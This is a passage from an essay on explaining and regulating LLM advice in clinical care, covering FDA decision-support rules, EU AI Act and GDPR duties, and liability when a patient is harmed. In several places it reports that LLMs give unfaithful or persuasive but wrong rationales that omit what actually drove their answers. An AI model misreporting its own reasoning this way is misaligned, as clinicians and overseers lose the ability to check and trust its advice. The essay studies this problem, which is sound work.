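The comparison with drugs shows that a treatment can deserve trust before anyone can explain how it works. But a drug trial tests one substance for a stated use, and the tablets sold afterwards contain the same substance, whereas an LLM can change after it has been tested, even if its name stays the same.

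Clinicians also use one LLM for many purposes. If it answers 97% of 950 common questions correctly and 60% of 50 unusual ones, its overall accuracy is 95%, a figure that doesn't show how much less reliable it is on unusual questions. Testing each kind of question separately takes many cases. If a model makes no serious errors in 300 cases of one kind, its true error rate for that kind is probably below 1%. For 20 kinds of question, a hospital would need 6,000 cases, and it would have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model.

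Results may not carry over to a new setting either. One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen describes a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data, as they would with the participants in a drug trial. This works for a model trained on eye photographs from known patients. An LLM learns from vast amounts of text, so the clinician would have to compare the patient with those in a later clinical test, if there was one.

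Another of the quoted critics raises a more basic difference. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works but does know why they chose it for this patient, and might not prescribe it to someone very unlike the people in the trials. An LLM helps to make that choice, so a doctor who simply follows its advice may not know why the drug was chosen or how it works.

Durán and Jongsma offer a better comparison, the MRI scanner, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding it. But engineers understand how a scanner produces an image and which faults can distort it, while nobody has a comparable account of when an LLM will go wrong.

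A hospital could still test an LLM much as a regulator tests a drug. It would fix the model version, test it on one clinical question with the hospital's own clinicians and patients, and repeat the test after every change. A model that passed for transfusions in stable patients would be approved only for that use. London similarly proposes restricting each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate. Either approach would be much narrower than using a chatbot that takes questions on every specialty.

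### What clinicians owe their patients

The opposing argument starts from the clinician's duties:

1. A clinician must be able to give a patient reasons for a treatment, notice when advice doesn't fit that patient, and respect what the patient values.
2. A clinician can't do these things without knowing how the system reached its advice.
3. So a clinician should not act on advice from a system that nobody can explain.

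Few people would dispute the duties. Whether they require an explanation of the system depends on the duty.

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that a treatment decision is justifiable to patients only if it fits their values and they can see that it does. A bare recommendation makes this difficult. Advice to transfuse rests on an unstated judgement about how to weigh the harm from anaemia against the danger of fluid overload, and the 58-year-old might weigh them differently.

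But knowing how the model works would not settle that question for him. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups would be putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that the threat to patients' autonomy comes from a lack of choice, not from opacity. They want systems to rank several suitable treatments and describe their risks and side effects, so that the doctor and patient can discuss them. The patient then needs to know whether the estimates are accurate, which has to be tested.

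The best reason to want a faithful explanation is that it can expose a weakness that nobody thought to look for. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) describes a hypothetical woman who comes to an emergency department feeling unwell and slightly confused. An AI system rates her risk of sepsis as low, so senior doctors see other patients first, and several hours later she goes into septic shock. She had been taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and the system relied heavily on a fast pulse as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who knew this could have realised that her normal pulse was only weak evidence against sepsis. Knowing the system's overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Testing could have, but only if somebody had thought to test patients on beta-blockers separately.

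Ibrahim and Hudson would require more explanation as the risk to patients rises, and would accept an opaque model for scheduling appointments. For high-risk uses, they ask for the main clinical features behind an output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the system's known reliability for patients like the one being treated. An LLM can easily write out the features and reasoning for any patient, but the experiments on chain of thought give little assurance that they would be true, and the system's reliability has to be established by tests.

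### Models that people can follow from the start

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed avoiding unreliable explanations by replacing black boxes in high-stakes decisions with models that people can understand directly. This is practical for a risk score based on a dozen measurements. Rudin also denies that such models have to be less accurate, according to a paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote. Blackman and Veerapen reply that understandable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can at most equal the best overall. That is true, but the two may be equally accurate, and a hospital has to choose among models that exist. In anaesthesia, a simple regression sometimes matched the complex models.

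To meet Rudin's standard, an LLM would have to turn the patient's note into ideas that a clinician recognises, combine them by steps the clinician can follow, and let nothing else affect the recommendation. Steerling-8B contains named medical concepts, but most of its computation seems to bypass them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) concludes that interpretable design "seems impossible" for LLMs. Babic and colleagues are slightly more hopeful about complex models in general. They note that a simple substitute may exist if a much smaller set of quantities can represent the data, but finding such a set can be difficult.

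For now, hospitals can get closest to advice that can be explained by using a hybrid system like MedDEx, which uses written rules to choose treatments and therefore works only where such rules exist.

### Explaining an answer and justifying it

The remaining duty is to give the patient reasons, and people who demand an explanation often confuse two kinds of reason. Babic and colleagues separate *motivating reasons*, which moved someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which make the action right. An explanation of an LLM's answer should describe what produced it, while a justification should show that the answer is a good one.

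Reviewing a model's advice has been compared to the work of an American appeals court. The judges take the facts as the trial court found them and ask whether the stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors, without trying to discover what motivated the trial judge. Similarly, a clinician can check the 58-year-old's haemoglobin, look up the guideline, consider his heart and tell him why a slow transfusion makes sense. These reasons justify the transfusion even if the model was only copying the consultant's order.

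Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable model without understanding it, as long as its use is justifiable. They also give an example in which understanding would reduce trust. Suppose a transparent program allocates donor organs fairly, except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. People who can see that rule should not accept the result.

The distinction between explanation and justification has started to appear in practical advice. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026), which draws on Singapore's experience, suggests judging tools by their justifiability when they can't be explained. The German review *Responsible use of AI and robotics in medicine* (2026) calls the difference ethically decisive.

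Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, raise an objection that applies directly to LLMs. They imagine a doctor who hires a brilliant rhetorician to defend every decision. Patients would learn nothing from the speeches, because the rhetorician could defend bad decisions just as well. The repeated answers about the 58-year-old came close to this, giving reasonable arguments both for and against a transfusion.

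A convincing justification should reassure a clinician less the more often the model also writes one for a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time and writes a convincing justification for 95% of its right answers. If it also does so for 80% of its wrong answers, a convincing justification raises the probability that the answer is right only from 85% to 87%. If it does so for 20% of its wrong answers, the probability rises to 96%. The studies of readers suggest that LLMs are closer to the first case, at least when the reader doesn't check the evidence independently.

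A second model could check the justifications and reject the bad ones. But Lim and colleagues point out that if that model were both accurate and good at justifying its conclusions, the hospital could get the recommendation from it instead.

An imperfect explanation may still help someone who uses it to decide what to investigate. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Christian Bjerring (2026) argue in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. In the sepsis case, a high importance score for the pulse might have prompted a doctor to ask what drugs the woman was taking. That question would have been worth asking even if the score had been badly inaccurate.

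### Do doctors explain themselves any better?

People also give false accounts of their own decisions. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. The early LLMs that favoured an answer because of its position similarly left this out of their explanations.

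Lim and colleagues note that experienced doctors, too, often reach a conclusion by intuition and can't say how. It would be a double standard to reject an LLM solely because it can't give a true account of its own workings.

A hospital can still question a doctor in ways that it can't question an LLM. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that human decisions remain open to questioning through testimony, context and professional reflection. An investigator can ask the doctor what they saw and when, then compare the answer with the notes and with what colleagues remember. The doctor may be mistaken about their motives, but they witnessed the events. An LLM asked about an earlier answer generates new text, which may describe a method it never used, as happened when a model explained how it added 36 and 59.

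A doctor who learns about the woman on beta-blockers can also apply the lesson to the next patient, and to other drugs that slow the heart. Correcting an LLM in conversation doesn't change its stored numbers, so it may make the same mistake with the next clinician. An LLM also can't be penalised the way a doctor can by losing their licence, so any responsibility has to fall on people.

However, an LLM is easier to examine for bias than a doctor. A hospital can submit the same note 1,000 times and change only the patient's race, but no doctor could judge the same patient afresh each time. A biased doctor may also be unaware of the bias, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were unaware that the position of the stockings affected their choice.

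### When the clinician cannot supply the reasons

Clinicians can justify a recommendation most easily on subjects they know well, but many consult an LLM about subjects they don't. Lim and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which a doctor favours one treatment and an opaque model with a better record than most doctors recommends another. If the doctor ignores the model, the patient will probably do worse. If the doctor follows the model, they act against their own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, and can tell the patient little more than that the computer recommended the treatment.

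In the earlier example of 100 patients, there were 38 cases where only the model or only the clinician was right, and the model was right in 24 of them (63%). This is a reason to take the model's advice seriously, but the figure is an average and leaves out what a doctor may know about a particular patient, such as that the patient takes a beta-blocker.

Lim and colleagues cite a proposal by Kempt and Nagel that another practitioner should settle disagreements between a doctor and a model. A colleague can examine the patient, look at the evidence and give reasons that the first doctor can question. Even if the model was wrong, it was useful because it prompted a second look. In an emergency there may be no time for this, and the doctor may have to choose between their own judgement and the model's record. The hospital should therefore decide beforehand which emergency questions it has tested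 the model on thoroughly enough for a doctor to follow its advice.

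## Who answers for harm, and what must be explained by law?

A doctor who follows a model's advice may later have to defend the decision. Suppose a 74-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation is about to go home after treatment for a bleeding ulcer. Her doctor asks an LLM whether to restart her anticoagulant, which lowers her risk of stroke but raises her risk of bleeding. The model recommends restarting it that day, and the doctor agrees. Four days later she has a serious bleed, and the doctor has to explain the decision to an inquiry.

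The advice was not obviously wrong. Landon and colleagues put a similar case to six AI systems, which recommended restarting the drug in 17 of 30 runs. The inquiry therefore has to find out what the doctor, the hospital and the company each owed the patient, and how much of the model's advice any of them had to be able to explain.

### When decision support escapes device regulation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes decision support that meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. In short, the software must:

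1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors, such as a heart tracing;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient;
4. be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

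The fourth criterion is the closest thing in US device law to a duty to explain clinical advice, but it is a condition for avoiding regulation. A company that can't meet it may still sell its software under FDA's rules for devices.

The FDA's non-binding guidance on the criteria recommends that developers meet the fourth by describing, in plain language, the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and flag any that are missing. The guidance does not recommend providing a way to check how the software got from the data to its answer.

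FDA would regulate two of its example programs as devices because they don't explain enough about their recommendations. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram, but clinicians can't see which parts of the record it uses, whether its test data resembled their own patients, or which variables most influenced the suggestion. The other ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but it doesn't supply the full studies or identify those that best match the patient.

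### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version. Critics had accused that version of adding conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that FDA didn't ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The four criteria, which are part of the statute, stayed the same.

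FDA still considers that software fails the third criterion if it gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The anticoagulant question has two defensible answers, so software intended to answer it with a bare "restart" would not qualify for this leniency. A list of options, with considerations for each, would be safer for the company, but the systems that Landon and colleagues tested mostly gave one firm answer. (Whether a particular product is a device also depends on what its maker intends it for, so a general chatbot may fall outside these rules even if doctors use it every day.)

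FDA's other change is to consider urgency only under the fourth criterion. It reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis of a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease may therefore escape regulation, while one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a device, as does a sepsis alarm.

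### Could an LLM's written reasons pass the test?

An official said at a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that LLM software may meet the fourth criterion if it lets a clinician adequately review the basis of its recommendations. This statement mostly repeats the criterion and leaves open what counts as a "basis".

An LLM can supply much of the basis for a recommendation if "basis" means the supporting evidence. It can list the woman's stroke risk, the date of her ulcer treatment and the relevant guideline, and her doctor can check each item. But a written rationale is not enough if "basis" means whatever produced the recommendation, because models often leave out factors that influenced their answers.

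FDA's guidance mostly describes evidence, but FDA also recommends showing how the logic was applied to the patient, and it criticizes the mammogram program for hiding the variables that influenced its suggestions. An LLM can list key variables for every patient, and the list will look like what FDA wants, but the guidance doesn't require developers to test whether those variables actually influenced the recommendation. Under the current wording, an LLM that gives its sources, states its inputs and has good validation results could plausibly pass even if its stated reasons are unfaithful.

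The criterion also depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians review, and they may not actually review it. FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing, but at the briefing the official had no specific recommendations on what the testing should show. An obvious test would be to plant errors in the advice and count how many clinicians catch them. The experiments on readers suggest that many products would do badly on such a test.

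FDA may eventually base approval of LLM devices more on performance than on explanation. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes no change in policy, but RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as considering a "competency-based approach" inspired by the way human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

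### The federal label for predictive tools

Separate US rules cover electronic health records. Hospitals need certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what its known risks are.

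The government is now withdrawing this requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised the change on 26 October 2026 in the HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December, and the rest on 1 January 2027. In early December, the requirement is therefore still formally in force, but it will end within weeks.

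ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but the final rule, HTI-5, removes 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes this as a significant retreat, but the rule still removed the AI requirement. The argument for HTI-5 is cost. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports expected savings of $1.55 billion.

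The label described the tool in general, so it could never have explained why a model gave a particular answer. It also didn't cover a chatbot that a doctor opened separately from the record system. But it could have helped the inquiry or, better still, the hospital beforehand. If a developer had tested its tool only on patients without recent bleeding, the label might have shown that. A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract, though a small one may lack the bargaining power.

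### The EU's AI Act, postponed

The European Union's AI Act is more direct. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which will include most software that counts as a medical device and informs diagnosis or treatment. Under Article 13, the provider must make such a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

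Neither article requires a faithful account of how each answer was produced. Article 13 mentions information relevant to explaining the output only where the system can provide it. Still, a hospital could hardly claim effective oversight if its clinicians had no way to recognise bad advice.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, partly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

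| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's duties for medical devices could shrink before they take effect. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. A separate bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would change how the AI Act lists medical device law. If the bill is adopted as proposed, most high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

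Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to a patient's right to an explanation. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made it to explain clearly what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A hospital could probably comply without knowing what happened inside the model. It might write that the doctor consulted an LLM, which recommended restarting the patient's medication, and that the doctor agreed because the risk of stroke seemed greater than the risk of bleeding.

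But Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III. A patient whom an AI system ranked as low priority in an emergency department could rely on Article 86 once the rules for those systems apply. The woman with the ulcer probably could not, because software that advises on drugs is normally classed as high-risk for being a medical device, not for being listed in Annex III. The law on consent would still require her doctor to give her an ordinary explanation of her treatment.

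### A credit check and the "logic involved"

Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain automated decisions can already demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what this phrase means (case C-203/22).

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the credit company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, which a complex formula would not do. The court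 suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

A company can't withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest against the person's, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains.

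The ruling covers decisions made *solely* by automated means, so it seems not to apply to a doctor who asks a model for advice and then decides. But in a 2023 credit case, the same court had already treated calculating a score as an automated decision in itself, because the lender drew strongly on the score. A hospital might face the same argument if its staff almost always followed a model's triage ranking. No ruling has yet extended this reasoning to clinical advice.

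If the law required a hospital to explain an LLM's recommendation, the task would be harder than explaining a credit score. With a fixed formula, a company can calculate exactly how much a higher income would have raised the score. With an LLM, the hospital could only estimate the effect of a change by running the model repeatedly on edited notes. Those estimates could meet the court's suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result. Describing the principles "actually applied" is much harder, and the model's own rationale can't be assumed to describe them.

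### Following or rejecting the advice

Whether the doctor has to compensate the patient depends on law separate from these rules. In most countries this is negligence law, which varies between countries and between US states. Broadly, the patient has to prove that the doctor's care fell below what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have provided, and that this caused the injury.

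If a patient is harmed, a court compares the treatment with accepted practice, so the ruling depends less on the AI than one might expect. The doctor's position is roughly as follows.

| What the AI recommended | What the doctor did | Doctor's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted care | Followed it | Usually safe |
| Accepted care | Rejected it and did something unusual | Exposed, with a written warning on record |
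| Unusual care | Followed it | Exposed, unless there was good independent support |
| Unusual care | Rejected it and gave accepted care | Usually safe, even if the AI was right |

The last two rows give doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. That limits the harm from bad advice, but also the benefit from a model that is better than current practice. This could change if consulting a model became part of accepted care, because failing to use one might then be negligent.

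An AI system's advice may affect how jurors judge a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, doctors gained no comparable protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI system had found it.

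The participants read short summaries and did not deliberate with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ. But a doctor who knew of the results would have a motive to follow AI advice even against their own judgement. Court decisions offer limited help so far. When Mello and Guha reviewed the subject in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, they had to rely largely on cases about ordinary software.

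In the anticoagulant case, the doctor's best defence is that many competent doctors would have restarted the drug. Pointing out that the model recommended it adds little. The defence would be much weaker if the doctor had not told the model about the ulcer, or had ignored a guideline that the model cited correctly.

### When the hospital or the company may be liable

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees. It can also be negligent itself, for instance by giving staff a model it never tested on relevant patients, or by ignoring reports of errors. In the US, many doctors are not hospital employees, so the hospital's own negligence can matter more there.

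Suing the company is harder, at least in the United States. Product liability allows an injured person to claim for a defective product, but courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In many states, the patient would also have to show that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult when nobody can identify the part of the model that went wrong. The company can argue that it warned doctors to check every answer and that the doctor made the decision. Its contract with the hospital may also shift the cost.

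A new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, will make European law more favourable to patients. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. The patient doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply.

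The Directive also eases the burden of proof when a product is too complex for a patient to analyse. If that complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the injury, the patient only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company has to rebut the presumption. For LLMs this may be more useful than a right to an explanation, because the company bears the consequences when nobody can explain the output.

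### What the inquiry can recover

The inquiry into the woman's bleed can ask for these records, provided somebody saved them at the time:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, with any attached notes | Whether the model had the facts about the ulcer |
| The full answer, with its time and citations | What the doctor could have read and checked |
| Any passages the software retrieved | Whether the sources supported the advice |
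| Model version, hidden instructions, temperature and seed | Whether anyone could repeat the run |
| Test results for similar questions | Whether the hospital or company should have expected errors |
| The doctor's note | The reasons the doctor gave before the bleed |

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Patients often have two or three years to sue, so a hospital should keep these logs as long as the rest of the patient's file. It should also agree in advance with the company that supplies the model on access to any records the company holds. Without that access, it can be impossible to reconstruct the original run if the company has retired the model version or switched between models without disclosing it.

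Even complete records would not reveal the cause of the advice. The model's stated reasons can't establish whether it gave the ulcer any weight.

If the same version of the model is still available, the inquiry can run it repeatedly on the original note and on altered ones. Suppose the model recommends restarting the drug in 18 of 20 runs with the original note, and in 19 of 20 with every mention of the ulcer removed. The ulcer then seems to have had little influence on the model, which would be alarming and a good reason to stop using it for such questions. But this explanation is probabilistic, so it wouldn't establish what happened in the one run that the doctor read.

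The inquiry must also establish whether the advice caused the bleed, a medical question that doesn't depend on how the model works. Suppose that among 100 patients like her, 8 have a serious bleed if they restart at once and 4 do if they wait. About half of those who bleed after restarting at once would have bled even if they had waited. A civil court normally requires more than a 50% chance that the error caused the injury, so her claim would narrowly fail on these figures. If 10 bled after restarting at once, the chance would be 60% and she could succeed.

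The inquiry can probably decide whether the doctor was negligent without learning why the model advised restarting. It does need the doctor's own reasons, so the note should say more than "Restarted on AI advice". It should record that the ulcer had healed, that the patient's risk of stroke was high, and that she understood the danger of bleeding and agreed. The lack of an explanation from the model matters more when the inquiry considers the company's responsibility or how to prevent similar cases.

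### Should the doctor carry the responsibility?

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US doctors, said in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI is responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It also said the doctor should be ready to give reasons for following or rejecting them.

There is a good case for holding the doctor responsible. The doctor has examined the patient, can check the facts and the guideline, and can refuse the advice, all without knowing how the model works. Holding the doctor responsible also gives the patient one identifiable person to question and the doctor a strong incentive to be careful. Some doctors would check the model's advice less if they could blame the software.

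The American Medical Association (AMA) holds that liability should fall on those best placed to know an AI system's risks and avert them, and that anyone who forces doctors to use a system should be liable for doing so. In 2025 it called for clinical AI to be explainable, with independent bodies, not developers, judging whether it is. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities* reports that the AMA, in a statement to a Senate committee, asked for physicians to be full partners from design to deployment. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that other groups representing doctors and hospitals have told FDA that technology companies should answer for the safety of generative AI devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them.

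These groups have an interest in moving liability elsewhere, but the evidence partly supports their position. The experiments on readers showed that clinicians often fail to catch bad advice. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. The FDA's fourth criterion could put doctors in this position. It exempts a company from device regulation because the doctor is supposed to review the basis of the advice, and the doctor then answers for not having done so.

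Blaming individual doctors is also a poor way to find a fault in a model. Suppose 10,000 doctors each ask a model five questions about anticoagulants a year, and one answer in 500 is dangerous. That makes 100 dangerous answers a year, but each doctor has only about a 1% chance of receiving one. A doctor who does will see what looks like an isolated mistake. Only the company, or someone who collects reports from many hospitals, could see the pattern. The American Hospital Association (AHA) has accordingly asked the FDA for standards that would make vendors and developers evaluate AI devices after hospitals start using them.

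It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could have checked. If the doctor never mentioned the patient's ulcer to the model, the doctor is responsible for the bleed. If the hospital approved the model for anticoagulant advice without testing it on patients who had recently bled, the hospital should share that responsibility. If the company released a new version that handled such patients worse and told nobody, the company deserves most of the blame. Dividing responsibility this way depends more on good records than on an explanation from the model.

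Some patients may still have nobody to claim against, because a model can make errors that no reasonable test would have found. New Zealand compensates many injuries from medical treatment without requiring proof of fault. A scheme like that might compensate the woman even if the inquiry never discovered why the model recommended the drug.
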